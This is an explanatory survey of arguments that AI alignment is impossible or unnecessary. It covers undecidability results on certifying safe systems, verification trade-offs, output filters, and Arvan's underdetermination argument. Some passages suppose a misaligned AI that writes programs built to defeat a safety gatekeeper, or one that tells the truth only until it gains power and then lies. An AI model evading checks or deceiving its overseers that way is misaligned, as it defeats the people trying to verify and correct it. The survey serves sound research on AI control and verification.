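# Arguments that AI alignment is impossible or unnecessary

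## What is being claimed when alignment is called impossible or unnecessary?

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to act in accordance with a specified alignment target, such as its developers' intentions or human values. A system that departs from its target is misaligned. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who gives a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Alignment is now a research field, and its critics argue either that nobody can align advanced AI or that nobody needs to. "Impossible" and "unnecessary" both cover claims of very different strength, and people often take a good argument for a modest claim as proof of a drastic one.

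### Aligned with what?

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates the technical question of how to make a system reliably do what it should from the normative question of what it should do. It then goes through the candidate targets for alignment. To see how much these targets differ, suppose a household assistant runs a family's locks, heating, shopping and medicine orders, and the parents have told it to keep the family safe.

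An assistant that follows the parents' instructions literally may lock the doors and never open them. Gabriel's real example is the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners, in which an AI agent that had learned to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Aligning the assistant with what the parents intend avoids this problem, but intentions can be ill-informed or cruel. The parents may mean to keep a teenage daughter "safe" from all her friends. If the assistant follows revealed preferences, meaning those shown in behaviour, it reorders the father's cigarettes every week. If it follows informed preferences, it does what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts, but he could still want to smoke or to hurt somebody. Aligning it with interests, meaning what is objectively good for people, rules out the cigarettes but not stealing a neighbour's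 medicine for the family's benefit. Gabriel turns to values because of cases like this. An assistant aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that, so somebody has to choose the values. Gabriel takes the central problem to be finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than discovering the true morality.

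People also have to set the target before they know the outcome. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that almost any harm can be called "unintended" after a disaster, and then misalignment explains every failure and no test can refute it. If the assistant calls an ambulance for a sick child and the ambulance crashes, the family is harmed, but the assistant has done nothing misaligned.

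Most of the systems now in dispute are language models, which developers make in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values) learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the values slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, whether helpful or vile.

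Developers then train it on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from the comparisons to score answers as people would. Reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to increase a numerical reward, then moves the language model towards answers that score well. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international expert review, improvements in ability also increasingly come from work done after pretraining. The pretraining text is evidence of what people write, and the comparisons are evidence of what the raters liked, but neither contains the target itself. Several arguments against alignment start from that gap.

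### How impossible?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a well-known pessimist about AI, once noted that people use "impossible" either to mean that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or to mean "I can't see any way to do that." Arguments that alignment is impossible also differ in what they claim can't be done.

The strongest claim is that no aligned system can exist. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, comes closest to it, arguing that there is no possible world in which humans control a superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rudnick reasons that a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human, and that whoever limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. A human who limited it would therefore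 have to be both less intelligent than it and at least as intelligent, which is a contradiction.

The argument depends on the premise about limiting. Rudnick raises the counterexample of a parasitic fungus that steers the ants it infects, though it is surely less intelligent than they are. The reply is to restrict the premise to superintelligences, where no such counterexample is available. This avoids the problem but doesn't explain why limiting should start to require equal intelligence at exactly that level. The conclusion also concerns control rather than alignment. If the household assistant's makers gave it the right goals, and nobody in the family could overrule it, it would be uncontrolled but aligned. Rudnick denies that instilling goals before a system becomes superintelligent amounts to genuine control, but even if that is right, the family would still be safe.

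A weaker claim is that aligned systems are possible but nobody can reliably build one. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) describes a "fundamental logical contradiction", which sounds like the claim that aligned systems cannot exist, but one of its main results is that the set of safe policies has measure zero. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation, and a set has measure zero if a random draw from the whole space has probability zero of landing in it. The whole numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, yet it is easy to name one. Taken at face value, the result therefore rules out finding a safe policy by blind sampling, but it doesn't establish whether training resembles blind sampling.

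Yudkowsky is also pessimistic about building aligned AI, but for practical reasons. "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle," he wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. They don't have that textbook, and he expects no second chances because the first serious failure would kill everyone. In the version of the essay that MIRI now hosts, he clarifies that he would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require perfect or "provable" alignment, a match with exact human values, or certainty of survival. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes an April 2022 post on MIRI's strategy, which said that humanity "isn't going to solve" alignment.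 No theorem could confirm or refute that claim, because it is a forecast about what people will do.

Even if someone builds an aligned assistant, the family may have no way to prove that it is aligned. A certificate is a proof or guarantee that a system has a stated property in every case covered. According to the best-known negative results, whether a system has such a property is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers the question correctly for every system. An assistant may still be aligned without a certificate, just as a nanny may be trustworthy even if the parents can't prove it. If certificates were available, unreliable building methods would matter less, because developers could make many systems and keep one that passed, provided that at least one was aligned.

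Other arguments concern what happens after the assistant is delivered. The forum essay *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* asserts that no method exists to contain the global feedback effects of machinery that learns and sustains itself. On this view, the assistant may suit the family perfectly on its first day but drift from its purpose over years of repairing and changing itself. The argument would not apply to an assistant that the family replaces every year.

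The mildest claim is that AI cannot be made perfectly safe. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) concludes that we can at best achieve "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe. In the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) keeps the qualifier, writing that advanced AI cannot be "fully" controlled. One objection is that locks and smoke alarms are imperfect too, yet people find them worth buying. Yampolskiy replies that partial safety is not enough when human extinction is at stake. Großmann gives a less dramatic reply, that rare failures add up. If an assistant fails dangerously once in a million days and is installed in ten million homes, there will be about ten dangerous failures a day. Both replies concern how low the failure rate has to be, which a proof that it cannot be zero does not establish.

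If no aligned assistant can exist, then nobody can build one, truthfully certify one or keep one aligned. The reverse does not follow, because a family could own an aligned assistant that nobody knew how to make again, that nobody could certify, and that would go wrong in ten years. Defenders of alignment are no more careful with their words. A forum post titled *what do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle* complains that researchers confidently assert solvability in one sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, however, remarks in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that a problem being solvable doesn't mean it has been solved.

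### How unnecessary?

Someone who calls alignment work unnecessary may think that AI systems will end up aligned without anyone setting out to align them. One version of this view, alignment by default, holds that ordinary training on human text and feedback produces largely aligned systems. Another holds that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out morality for itself. This second version conflicts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Both versions contradict the claim that no aligned system can exist.

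A different claim is that misaligned systems would do no harm. An assistant that cares only about the electricity bill is misaligned, but if it can only suggest thermostat settings, the family loses little. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) considers an argument with two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. It classifies the ways humanity could survive into the far future by which premise fails. A technical plateau that keeps AI weak would make the first premise false, whatever the systems' goals were.

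In the last variant, the assistant may be both misaligned and dangerous, and safety depends on other safeguards, such as a spending limit, a door that opens by hand or a neighbour who looks in. Engineers call layering such protections defence-in-depth. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes AI developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring, so that the failure of any one matters less. Because training is one of those layers, the practice isn't evidence that developers could drop alignment and rely on the rest.

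Proving any one of these claims does not settle the others. If good assistants do not come about by default, the bad ones could still be harmless, and the spending limit could still work even if some are dangerous.

### Earlier catalogues

The forum page *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* collects positions that imply nobody needs to worry about superintelligence, and gives them invented labels such as "Fizzlers" and "Why-skeptics". *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) is the fullest inventory of arguments for impossibility. It sorts impossibility theorems, which prove that no method can meet a stated set of conditions all at once, and some unproved conjectures by the mechanism that produces the limit.

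| Mechanism | Source of the limit | Example from the survey | In the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No formal procedure settles every question of a given kind | Rice's theorem on the properties of programs | No checker sorts every possible assistant into safe and unsafe |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same observations | Limits on inferring preferences from behaviour | The father's shopping does not reveal whether he wants to smoke or fails to stop |
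| Induction | Finite experience fits many models | "No free lunch" theorems on learning | A year of quiet nights fits many rules for what to do in a flood |
| Trade-offs | Several desirable conditions conflict | Arrow's theorem on voting | No way of combining the family's rankings meets every reasonable condition |
| Intractability | Time or memory runs out | Limits on efficient learning | The right answer exists, but the fire is faster than the computation |

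A second axis records the domain, which is "symbolic" for results about formal mathematical models and "data" for results about systems that learn from observation. The scheme is useful for finding new theorems, since a mechanism that limits one kind of system may well limit another. It does not grade conclusions by strength, though the survey's table has a column for whether each result is proven. Goodhart's law, roughly the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, is marked "no". Yampolskiy's own uncontrollability result is marked "yes", but only "under degenerate conditions".

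### Does control require solving the unsolvable?

Yampolskiy offers that result as a general argument against the whole enterprise. He asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, and he deliberately takes the hardest instance, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He agrees that a program for noughts and crosses is fully controllable. His conclusion is therefore a worst-case result. It applies to the hardest instances of the problem, and typical instances may still be easy.

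Part of the case for impossibility is a paradox about orders. Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even on a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where that is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it drives to the gym because it has decided that the passenger needs exercise. The paradox arises when an explicitly controlled machine is given the order "Disobey!", because whatever it does, it fails to carry out the order. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that this proof applies equally to humans under orders and even to a person's control over themselves, and an assistant that cannot make sense of the order can still keep a family safe. Yampolskiy objects that delegated control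 is not control at all, and he treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

The more ambitious part is an argument that controlling AI is impossible. Its premises are that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving a sub-problem known to be unsolvable, and that controlling AI requires solving many such sub-problems, from control theory, computer science, social choice, economics and elsewhere. The inference is valid, and its key premise is that control requires solving those sub-problems in the full generality in which the impossibility theorems apply. Denying that premise defeats the argument even if all the rest is granted.

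The theorems borrowed from other fields mostly do not show that alignment is impossible. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that judges arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about the particular program they are writing. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this point against another paper that relies on the theorem. It notes that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement. The other borrowed theorems seem to have similar limits. Yampolskiy uses the Good Regulator Theorem to argue that people would need a model of a superintelligence to control it, but the theorem applies to optimal regulators, and Brcic and Yampolskiy concede that a sufficiently good regulator need not be optimal. Under the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning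 methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. However, the problems found in a household, for example, are not a random sample of all possible problems, and a method that exploits their regularities can beat the average.

Yampolskiy concedes that, in theory, designers need not face an arbitrary AI, but he uses conference attendance to estimate that they probably will. A big machine-learning conference drew some 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, from which he infers that about 1% of researchers care about safety. Even if they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, the chance that one of them builds the first general AI is only about 9%, which leaves a 91% chance of an arbitrary system. But a system whose makers neglected safety still has a known design and training history, so it is not a random program. Yampolskiy has also replaced the proof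 with an estimate. The estimate may be a fair reason to worry about who builds AI, but it cannot show that control is impossible, and the remedy it suggests is more safety researchers.

### Großmann's chain

Großmann's paper of November 2026 makes three linked claims, which are that alignment is not well defined, that it cannot be solved even where it is defined, and that solving it would not be sufficient. The argument for the first is that human values differ between people, conflict, and change, partly under the influence of AI systems themselves. The argument for the second is that verification, monitoring and training each leave some failures possible, so nobody can guarantee good behaviour across open-ended conditions. The argument for the third is that alignment does not carry over from one system to a society of them. If every family's assistant responds to a storm warning by ordering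 all the bottled water it can, each may be faithful to its family even as the shops run out.

Each link in the argument grants the point that the previous one disputed, so refuting one leaves the rest in place. But the links can conflict, because if alignment had no clear meaning, nobody could state the claim that aligned systems may still do harm. Großmann avoids this problem by conceding that people can specify narrow targets and even meet them under restricted conditions. "Not solvable" then means that there are no general guarantees that aligned systems can be reliably built and certified, which is a much milder claim than the title. "Not sufficient" also does not mean "unnecessary", since Großmann calls alignment an important form of risk control that needs political and institutional measures alongside it.

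### Four questions for any argument

The force of each argument depends on which alignment target it concerns. A proof that a family's preferences conflict has little bearing on an assistant meant to follow one parent's instructions. It also depends on the standard of success. For the most powerful systems, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) draws the line between "not very well aligned" and "misaligned" at human survival, while Yampolskiy wants 100% safety, so the same assistant could pass one test and fail the other. It also helps to identify the key premise, since the most technical step is often sound and the weak one may be a passing remark about what control requires. An argument that holds only in part can still change what researchers should do. For instance, a proof that nobody can certify every possible assistant is a reason to design the kinds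 that somebody can certify.

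## Can any procedure certify that an AI system is aligned?

Programmers trust a good sorting program because somebody has proved that it puts every possible list in order, not merely because it has sorted many lists. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) concludes that alignment cannot be certified this way, at least for systems that must behave well on an open-ended range of inputs. Several recent papers reach similar conclusions, and nearly all of them start from two theorems about computer programs that are decades older than language models.

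### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved it undecidable. If an algorithm D always answered correctly, a programmer could write a program G that takes another program's code, uses D to find out whether that program would finish when given its own code as input, and then does the opposite. When G is given its own code, it runs for ever if D predicts that it will finish, and finishes if D predicts that it will run for ever. D is wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists.

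Running a program until it finishes confirms that it does finish, but no amount of running can confirm that it never will, because a program still going after a thousand steps might stop at the next one.

Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. This includes nearly everything people want to know about programs. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. For example, the theorem applies to "never unlocks the door for a burglar" because that property concerns the program's behaviour. It doesn't apply to "at most a hundred lines long", which concerns the code and can be checked by counting lines.

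### A puzzle with a door behind it

The best-known application to AI safety is by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), whose paper on containing superintelligence drew the Cambridge reply about Pythagoras' theorem. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, credits them with the following construction. Given any program M and any input for it, one can build a household assistant that first runs M on that input internally, without touching anything in the house, and then unlocks the front door to whoever is outside if and only if M finishes. This assistant is safe exactly when M never finishes. Anyone with a checker that correctly sorted every assistant into safe and unsafe could therefore solve the halting problem by building the assistant for M and checking it. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, no such checker exists.

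M can be an ordinary search. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, the program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does the forbidden thing only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which the paper treats as an open problem, is that no such number exists. The program passed every test, in runs of up to a million steps. It may well never do the forbidden thing, but certifying that would require proving the conjecture. A comparison program built on the false claim that every square is below one million did the forbidden thing at step 1,001.

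The same reasoning applies to monitors that watch a system as it runs. Großmann cites a result from Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can always decide correctly whether a sufficiently expressive system's action will cause harm. If the assistant's next action is to start a script, judging that action means judging everything the script might ever do.

### Which rules can evidence confirm?

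In Pérez-Acle's more general version of the question, an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one to decide whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for allowing programs and another for forbidding them, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The question is whether both rulebooks could be complete.

A procedure can eventually detect every program that breaks the rule "never open the safe" by running the programs, but no procedure can certify every program that obeys the rule without also certifying some that break it. For two other rules, no procedure can even detect every violation. The first is a confidentiality rule, which requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it is given. Two reports that match so far may differ later, and if one is shorter, the program may still be writing it. The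 second rule requires that every request eventually get an answer. Answering today's request does not guarantee an answer to tomorrow's, and a request that is still waiting may yet get one.

The gaps also include programs that are neither huge nor exotic. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook fails to certify and that is about as long as the rulebook itself. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. No certificate can therefore exist, so the program searches forever and the safe stays shut.

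All these questions become answerable if programs have a deadline. If a program may run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can run it in isolation for an hour and observe what it does. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than that on every program, because somebody can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs written to defeat them. At every deadline, the seven faster gatekeepers were wrong and only the one that simulated the whole allotted time was right.

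Programs are much easier to check when nobody wrote them to defeat the gatekeeper. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all of them. The obstacle is therefore rare in random programs, but it always arises in programs written to defeat the gatekeeper, and a misaligned AI that knew how the gatekeeper worked would have a reason to write one.

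### Every program, or this one?

All these proofs concern a checker that must give the right verdict on every possible program. The argument against certification works only if alignment needs a checker that general. The Cambridge critics' point applies here, because the family needs a proof only for the assistant it buys.

A checker may also refuse whatever it cannot prove safe. The verifier in eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, already works this way. It inevitably rejects some safe programs, but a programmer can rewrite a rejected program in a form that the verifier can handle. In proof-carrying code, the programmer has to supply a safety proof with each program, and the checker only has to check the proof. Pérez-Acle lists both methods as exceptions that the theorem allows, because neither guarantees that every safe program will be admitted.

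So the premise is false as a general claim about certification, but the critics have a good practical point. According to Agarwal, all current methods of evaluating alignment provide evidence but no guarantee, so a checker that rejected every system it couldn't prove aligned would reject every large language model today.

### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the theorem for arbitrary systems and recommend building systems to which it doesn't apply. A neural network that passes its input through a fixed series of layers always finishes, because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input also has a fixed length of L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs. Alignment is then decidable in principle, because somebody could try every input and have a "judge",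 a program that encodes the alignment target, approve or reject each output. In practice this would take far too long, since a message of 125 characters at eight bits each already allows about 10^301 inputs.

Limiting the input matters as much as guaranteeing that the system halts. Suppose an assistant handles request number n by running a program M for n steps, then misbehaves if M has finished by then and behaves well otherwise. This assistant always halts. But it behaves well on every request exactly when M never finishes, so if n has no upper limit, a checker would have to solve the halting problem. The paper's title therefore overstates what halting alone can guarantee.

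Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions and is linear within each, so a checker can go through the regions instead of trying the inputs one by one. However, the number of regions can grow very quickly as networks get larger. Agarwal relies on a 2017 worst-case result that the checking problem is NP-complete, so no method is fast on every network if P and NP differ, as is generally assumed. Großmann cites a 2026 result that checking even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer, the design behind language models, is EXPSPACE-complete, so the worst cases need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

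Agarwal agrees that deployed language models, with their fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, are not Turing-complete, meaning that they cannot carry out every possible computation. The undecidability theorem therefore does not apply to them, but checking them in a reasonable time is still difficult. If an assistant can write programs and run them without limits on time or memory, the theorem does apply to those programs.

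Melo and colleagues make a more practical proposal, which is to filter a system's outputs instead of verifying the system. The judge checks each output before it takes effect and replaces any it disapproves of with a harmless one. Any system that always halts can have such a filter, however many inputs are possible, because the judge deals with one output at a time. The filtered system is aligned by construction, but only with the judge. In the household, the judge would have to approve unlocking the door at 3 a.m. for an ambulance crew but reject it for a burglar who has phoned ahead pretending to be a paramedic. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

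### Gumbau's answer from Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that confining AI to finite machines does not avoid the problem. The reply uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem, published in 1950, that no algorithm can list all and only the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic is the language of "for every object" and "there is an object", and a finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations among them.

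The proof relies on the halting problem. For any program M, a logician can write a statement that describes a table of a completed run, with each row showing what is in memory at one step. Such a finite table exists exactly when M finishes, so "there is no such table" is true in every finite structure exactly when M never finishes. An algorithm that listed all statements true in every finite structure would therefore eventually confirm, for each program that never finishes, that it never does, which no algorithm can do.

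Gumbau Mezquita infers from Trakhtenbrot's theorem that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, but grants that exhaustive search can decide it for any one fixed finite system. The theorem covers all finite machines at once, including machines bigger than anyone will ever build. For a family asking about the assistant in their own home, Melo and colleagues' result is the relevant one.

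There are two ways to press the objection further. First, even a fixed finite system can be too hard to check in practice, and Melo and colleagues admit that this is true in the worst case. Second, an AI that modifies itself could turn into any of the configurations, so the guarantee has to cover them all. If the AI has a fixed amount of memory, the number of things it can turn into is astronomical but finite, so the question is still decidable. If it can rent as many computers as it likes, its memory has no fixed limit and this reply no longer applies.

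### Must a certified system stop changing?

Gumbau Mezquita has a separate theorem about self-modification, modeled as an update rule that turns any system's code into the code of its next version. If the rule would make at least one safe system unsafe, and some further technical conditions hold, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the update will leave its status as safe or unsafe unchanged. This is again an application of Rice's theorem, here to the property of keeping the same status after the update.

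The paper draws a much bolder corollary from this, which does not follow. According to the paper, even if people know that a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be, so only systems that have stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But an algorithm may be unable to determine whether a system's status will change simply because it can't determine the current status, which the corollary assumes people already know.

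The paper's own example illustrates the gap. Suppose a system is safe if it answers every request, and the update produces a version that answers at most request number 0. Every new version is then unsafe, so someone who knows that the present version is safe can be certain, without computing anything, that the next one won't be. The corollary does hold for some other updates, such as ones that make the new version's safety depend on whether some previously irrelevant part of the old version ever finishes running. But developers can choose which updates to permit. If every new version keeps Melo and colleagues' filter, each one satisfies the judge even though its answers change.

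Gumbau Mezquita also makes a more modest point that holds up well. Checking takes time, so a system that starts using its new version at once acts for a while without a certificate. The remedy is for it to wait until the check is complete, which costs speed. (The paper considers having a second AI supervise the first as well, and argues that this only moves the problem up to the supervisor.)

### How much can a checker learn from outputs?

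Most AI evaluations check a system's outputs on some inputs, without reading code or tracing regions. Agarwal's result on finite observation applies to these evaluations. For any finite set of test inputs, two systems exist that give the same outputs on all of them but differ elsewhere, so that one is aligned and the other is not. The tester must give both the same verdict, and so either certifies a misaligned system or rejects an aligned one.

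The example system has one adjustable number, θ. Given a number x between 0 and 1, it outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when x is greater than 0.04 and at most 0.06. A tester who never tries an input in that range cannot tell them apart.

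But anyone who can read the value of θ can tell immediately whether the system is aligned. Even a tester who sees only outputs could try x = 0.05, for which the aligned system outputs 1 and the misaligned one 0. The quantitative version of the result avoids this by placing the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the tester has fixed the inputs, but a real tester usually knows the requirement. So the theorem holds for testing from the outside with no knowledge of how the system works. But a fast procedure may also read the network's parameters and reason about them, so the paper is wrong to assume that the theorem limits every fast procedure. Such reasoning may be very difficult for a large network, but the difficulty would come from the computation required rather than a lack of evidence.

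Agarwal combines this result with the hardness of checking networks to derive a trilemma. A procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the system. No procedure can be all three, but any two are achievable. Gumbau Mezquita derives the same trilemma from computational complexity alone, without relying on sampling. This argument is stronger because it applies even to a checker that can read everything.

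| Property given up | Existing method | What the family would get |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exhaustive solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou | A full guarantee for a small part, such as the heating controller, perhaps after a very long wait |
| Completeness | Bound propagation, which calculates limits on what the outputs can be | A guarantee for stated conditions, such as indoor temperatures from 5 to 40 degrees |
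| Soundness | Benchmarks, reward scores and attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour | A quick verdict on the whole assistant, which may be wrong |

In an experiment accompanying the trilemma, Agarwal trained a tiny network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units, to output at least 0.5 throughout a certain square, and applied a sound and fast form of bound propagation to larger and larger parts of it. The method certified up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the theorem guarantees, but it probably reflects a crude method. Thirty-two units can divide a two-dimensional input into at most 529 regions, so an exhaustive checker could easily check the whole square. The trained network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may break the rule somewhere, in which case withholding certification was correct.

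### Would a varied population of agents help?

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that, because of undecidability, nobody can guarantee that any one agent is aligned. They propose running many agents with different goals and ways of reasoning, so that none dominates and those closest to human interests can keep the others in check. IEEE Spectrum covered the idea in May 2026, and King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes the approach as managing misalignment instead of trying to eliminate it.

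*Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, bases the impossibility half of its argument on the familiar reduction from the halting problem, using an agent whose outputs settle down only if a simulated program finishes. It then wrongly infers that steering an AI must be impossible for the same reason as predicting it. No algorithm can predict for every program whether it will finish, but a timer can ensure that every program stops within an hour.

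The argument for using diverse agents is that, if they fail independently, the probability that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of five agents has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is about 41%, and one agent that controls a critical system may be enough to cause serious harm.

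The assumption of independence also fits badly with the experiment in the main paper. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten ethical debates, totaling 1,029 comments, in two settings. In one, a human expert tried to provoke proprietary models such as ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the other, two openly available models were instructed to provoke the other agents. The proprietary models seldom changed their opinions, while the open ones often did, and the two provocateurs influenced most of the other agents. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a diverse and therefore resilient population, but it also suggests that a few bad agents can sway the rest. If they can, failures will tend to happen together and the exponential estimate no longer holds. The debates also measured changes of opinion, not whether any group of agents prevented a harm.

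Several agents running together also amount to one larger program, so Rice's theorem applies to the group if it applies to the members. A varied population of agents may still be a useful layer of defence-in-depth, but that depends on how real agents fail and whether they fail together, not on undecidability.

### Building what somebody can prove

If nobody can certify arbitrary systems, developers who want certificates have to design their systems so that alignment can be proved. Melo and colleagues suggest starting with a small set of components with proven properties and combining them only through operations that preserve those properties, so that every resulting system has them too. They consider this close to the view of physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argue that provably safe systems are the only route to controllable general AI.

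The choice of property also matters. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a system meets by visibly doing something, instead of by never doing something. Evidence cannot always confirm that a program "never opens the door to a stranger." It can confirm that a program "gets a parent's approval before it first opens the door," because once the approval is on record, nothing later can undo it. However, this rule covers much less, since it does not restrict how the program opens the door after the first time.

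Even when alignment cannot be proved, testing can support a probabilistic guarantee. An assistant that fails dangerously on one day in a million has about a 5% chance of completing three million independent test days without a failure. Such a result, which 10,000 assistants could produce in 300 days, would therefore be good evidence that the true failure rate is below one in a million. This assumes that the test days resemble days in real homes and that somebody would recognise a failure. Agarwal points out that the second assumption is a problem for alignment, because evaluators cannot measure alignment directly and must score systems on proxies.

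*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest programme for provable AI safety. The programme has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may bound the probability of harm rather than rule it out. This approach responds directly to the argument from undecidability, because the verifier needs a proof only for the system that somebody wants to deploy and can reject any system without one. But the proof is only as reliable as the world model and the specification. For example, a proof that the assistant will never lock anyone in during a fire depends on a world model in which the smoke detectors work, and a theorem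 about programs can't establish that they work.

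## Can tests reveal which goal a system has learned?

Nobody has a proof of that kind for a large language model, so developers rely mostly on tests. A family could also test its assistant by asking it thousands of questions whose answers they already know. If it answers them all truthfully, they will probably conclude that it has learned to tell the truth. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that this conclusion is never justified, because an assistant that has learned to tell the truth until a certain date and then lie would give the same answers before that date. This is a case of underdetermination, in which the same evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses.

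### Arvan's argument

Arvan presented the argument as a proof in the journal AI & Society and retold it for a general audience in January 2025, in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model could have learned any of infinitely many functions, meaning rules that determine what it does in each situation.
2. All the evidence about which function it has learned, whether from its outputs or its inner workings, comes from a finite number of situations.
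3. For every aligned function that fits this evidence, infinitely many misaligned ones fit it equally well and differ only in situations that nobody has tested.
4. Researchers have no other reason to prefer the aligned function.
5. So they can never reliably tell that a model is aligned.
6. So they can never reliably align one.

The fourth premise is only implicit in the magazine article, but the argument doesn't work without it. As an example, Arvan compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth only until the model gains power over people, at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. That date has passed, but a later one could replace it.

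The basic issue has little to do with scale, although Arvan calls it one of scale and cites a model with about 1.75 trillion adjustable parameters. If a lamp has lit up every time somebody pressed its switch, that record fits both "lights up when pressed" and "lights up when pressed, until Friday". The step from 5 to 6 is also doubtful, since an assistant can be aligned even if nobody can confirm it.

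### Green and grue emeralds

The argument comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman chose a future time t and called a thing "grue" if somebody examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the second implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

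Whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words the speaker already has, so the date in the definition of "grue" does not by itself make the word more artificial than "green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before t and green otherwise, would need "green" defined as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise". Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, looks instead to the complexity of a theory's assumptions, and argues that complexity has to be defined together with what counts as a direct measurement.

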